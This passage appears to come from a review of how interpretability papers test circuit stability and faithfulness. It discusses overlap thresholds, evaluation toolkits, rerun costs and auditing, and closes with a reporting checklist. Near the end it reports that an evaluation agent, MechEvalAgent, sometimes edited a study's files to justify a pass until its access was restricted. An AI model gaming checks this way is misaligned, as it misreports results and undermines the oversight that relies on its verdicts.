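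No null test can choose between two circuits that both work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 if either component is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one with only B. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because they are the same size. But if we force A to 1 while the input is 0, the model outputs 1 and the circuit with only B outputs 0. Only the circuit with both components matches the model every time. A paper that claims to have found the connections a model uses should test its circuit by forcing components to different values like this, or report every circuit it found that passes its tests.

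### A bar of 0.8 for overlap

Méloux and colleagues recommend that papers report the average Jaccard index between circuits from at least 100 bootstrap resamples, along with how much the circuits' error varies. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is above 0.8. They also ask for results under several settings and several strengths of corruption.

Reporting the overlap is worthwhile, but the bar of 0.8 doesn't work well. In the paper's own bootstrap results, only one of the eight combinations of task and model clears it, and that circuit has a single edge. For circuits of equal size, an index of 0.8 means sharing about 89% of the edges. A circuit with nine edges or fewer can't stay above the bar if even one edge changes. Yet two random circuits that each keep 90% of a model's edges would pass, with an expected index of about 0.82.

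Correcting for chance solves part of this. Senthil Kumar compares circuits across three seeds and reports the Jaccard index, the ratio of that index to its value for random circuits of the same sizes, and containment (the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger one).

| Task | Jaccard index | Ratio to chance | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.53 | 205 | 0.93 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.68 | 59 | 0.89 |
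| Repeated word pair | 0.83 | 243 | 0.95 |
| Python documentation | 0.76 | 45 | 0.94 |

Three of the four tasks would fall short of the bar, although the smaller circuit lies almost entirely inside the larger one in all of them. For IOI, an index of 0.53 and a containment of 0.93 would be expected if one circuit had about 1.7 times as many edges as the other, so the instability is mostly in the size of the circuit.

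The ratio to chance can mislead as well. IOI has the lowest index but the second-highest ratio, because small circuits overlap very little by chance. Papers should give the index, the chance value and the sizes of both circuits. Wu and colleagues also plot the index against the number of edges, separately for each template.

Weighting edges by their effects would also help, as Méloux and colleagues suggest. A weighted index could divide the total effect of the shared edges by the total effect of all edges in either circuit. Suppose two circuits share 20 edges with an effect of 0.10 each, and each circuit has another 80 edges of its own with an effect of 0.002 each. The ordinary index is 20 / 180, or 0.11, and the weighted one is 2.00 / 2.32, or 0.86. Together they show that most of the edges are unreliable but have little effect.

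A fixed stability threshold could also change which methods people build. The easiest ways to pass are to keep more edges or to average over many runs, as *Certified Circuits* does to reach 0.973 on images. Averaging may be useful, but it doesn't make a circuit more faithful. A method should have to show both stability and faithfulness at the same circuit size.

### Panels of scores

Instead of setting a bar, some proposals ask for several kinds of evidence. The library CircuitKIT, which Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, runs six checks on a circuit:

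- How much of the behaviour survives when corrupted signals replace everything outside the circuit
- How much survives when zeros or averages replace it
- How similar the circuits from two samples of prompts are
- Whether the score holds up when the prompts are reworded or corrupted in another way
- Whether the circuit beats random circuits, and circuits chosen by the size of their weights
- Whether the circuit works on a related task

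Having all of these in one program removes many accidental differences between papers. The library also marks a faithfulness ratio as invalid when its denominator is too close to zero, which would have prevented some of the absurd percentages in earlier work.

The panel is less helpful for comparing methods. It scores attention heads, MLP blocks or neurons, so its stability figures don't apply to edges. For the random baseline, it reports how many standard deviations the circuit's faithfulness is above the average for random circuits, which can be a large number even when the circuit misses most of the behaviour. If random circuits have an average faithfulness of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01, a circuit with a faithfulness of only 0.20 is 19 standard deviations above the average.

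An optional seventh check is to repeat the discovery and measure how much results vary from run to run when the model is changed through its circuit. Seth and colleagues used a single seed in their experiments of this kind and left a larger test to future work.

Barez and colleagues recommend a broader set of measures that also covers whether people can understand and use the explanation. They want papers to report all the results, not only the favourable ones. They admit that any pass mark may be arbitrary and that the full set could require too many resources for large studies.

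MIB instead fixes the tasks, models and corrupted prompts, which makes scores comparable, but only for those choices. A leaderboard entry usually comes from one search, so it doesn't show how the result would differ if the method had searched on different prompts. A benchmark like MIB and a panel like CircuitKIT's complement each other, but neither replaces repeated runs.

### What the reruns would cost

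Bayat Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours for their Pythia study, 289 to choose thresholds and 447 to find circuits. If each run took 3.5 hours, as their slowest ACDC runs did, a hundred resamples would take 350 GPU-hours for one task in one model, almost half the total for their study. Twenty null models would take another 70 GPU-hours.

For EAP and EAP-IG, the same hundred resamples take little extra compute. Both methods score an edge by averaging over prompts, so a researcher can save each edge's score on each prompt once, then average the saved scores for each resample. For 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small, this means storing about 32 million numbers, or 130 megabytes. The model has to run again only to test the resulting circuits. ACDC and the mask methods must be rerun for each resample, because each one can change the whole search.

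Requiring 100 reruns of every method would be unreasonable. A slow method could use ten, as long as the paper reports that number and the interval accounts for it. Ten runs estimate a standard deviation to within about 24%, and 100 runs to within about 7%. Ten are enough to show that a lead of 0.01 is small compared with a spread of 0.05.

Sharing intermediate results, such as edge scores, would also let other researchers change the circuit size or the selection rule without repeating the search. The code release for *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) provides more than many papers do, with scripts and example commands for generating data, training the models, extracting circuits and varying the amount of pruning. But its list of contents doesn't mention saved edge scores.

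### Checking whole papers

Even a careful paper can contain mistakes that only appear when someone runs the code. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for the field to keep reviewing papers after publication. It proposes a public platform for replications, failed replications, criticism and small follow-up results, which are now scattered across forums and chat servers. Guidelines would come from these discussions, and the platform would track which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on.

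Lan and colleagues' main example is a pair of peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. This example is better evidence that such reviews are needed than that a platform would provide them. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would need active users, and they offer no trial of it. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, so they want guidelines to set only minimum requirements.

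AI agents could do some of the tedious work. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, which reads a study's report, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results and checks whether they extend to new data or models. The paper tests it on 30 pieces of interpretability research: ten replications and ten open-ended projects, all by AI agents, and ten code repositories written by people.

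The agent agreed with human judges on more than 80% of the checks. When it could not run code, agreement fell to about 45%. It caught 67 of the 87 failures that the judges found and reported 51 that they did not. The judges averaged 2.2 hours per study. The agent usually took less than half an hour on the AI agents' studies and about an hour on the repositories written by people.

More than 90% of the studies failed at least one check on reproducibility. Many of these failures were mundane, such as missing packages or code that no longer ran. Others affected the conclusions:

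- A study of how a model predicts acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit. Its code had used only the first 20 examples, and the full dataset gave 0.72.
- A replication of the IOI circuit concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance.
- A study of unanswerable questions presented a circuit as important, but removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts.

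The first error made the original result look worse than it was, so these errors don't always inflate results. The third error shows the value of a random baseline, since the study's own results already contained the evidence against the claim.

These numbers should be read with some caution. AI agents produced two thirds of the studies, so the failure rate is not an estimate for published papers. Three of the paper's own authors served as the human judges, with one judge per study. The judging agent ran three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, which catches more problems but also produces more false alarms. Some disagreements were about trivial matters, such as whether repeated code counts as redundant. In early tests, the agent sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access.

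If someone reruns a comparison with the same code, prompts and seed and gets the same lead of 0.05, that rules out a reporting error, but it doesn't show that the lead would hold on another sample of prompts. An agent that can rerun a study in an hour could also rerun it with ten prompt sets, at least for the fast methods, and that would be more informative than checking only whether the original number reproduces.

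### A checklist

| What to report | Failure it would expose |
|---|---|
| Whether the claim concerns the edges, the score or the ranking of methods | A better score presented as proof that the method found the model's real connections |
| The lead on each prompt set, with both methods on the same sets, and an interval | A gain smaller than the normal variation between prompts |
| Results for several seeds or search orders, where the method has them | A lucky run |
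| Results for each task and each template separately | A gain that exists only on IOI, or a circuit that mixes two mechanisms |
| Scores at several circuit sizes, with edge counts after pruning | A ranking that reverses at another size, or circuits of unequal size |
| Scores under a second ablation and a second output measure | A method that wins only under the conditions it was trained for |
| All settings tried for each method, and the prompts used to choose between them | A lead that comes from picking the best of many tries |
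| Scores for connected random circuits of the same size, and for a search on shuffled labels | A circuit that works because it is large, or whose parts are active on any text |
| Overlap between reruns, with circuit sizes and the overlap expected by chance | Edges that change from run to run, or that recur only because the circuit is large |
| Code, edge scores and results for each prompt | A baseline that isn't the published method, or scores from different test sets |
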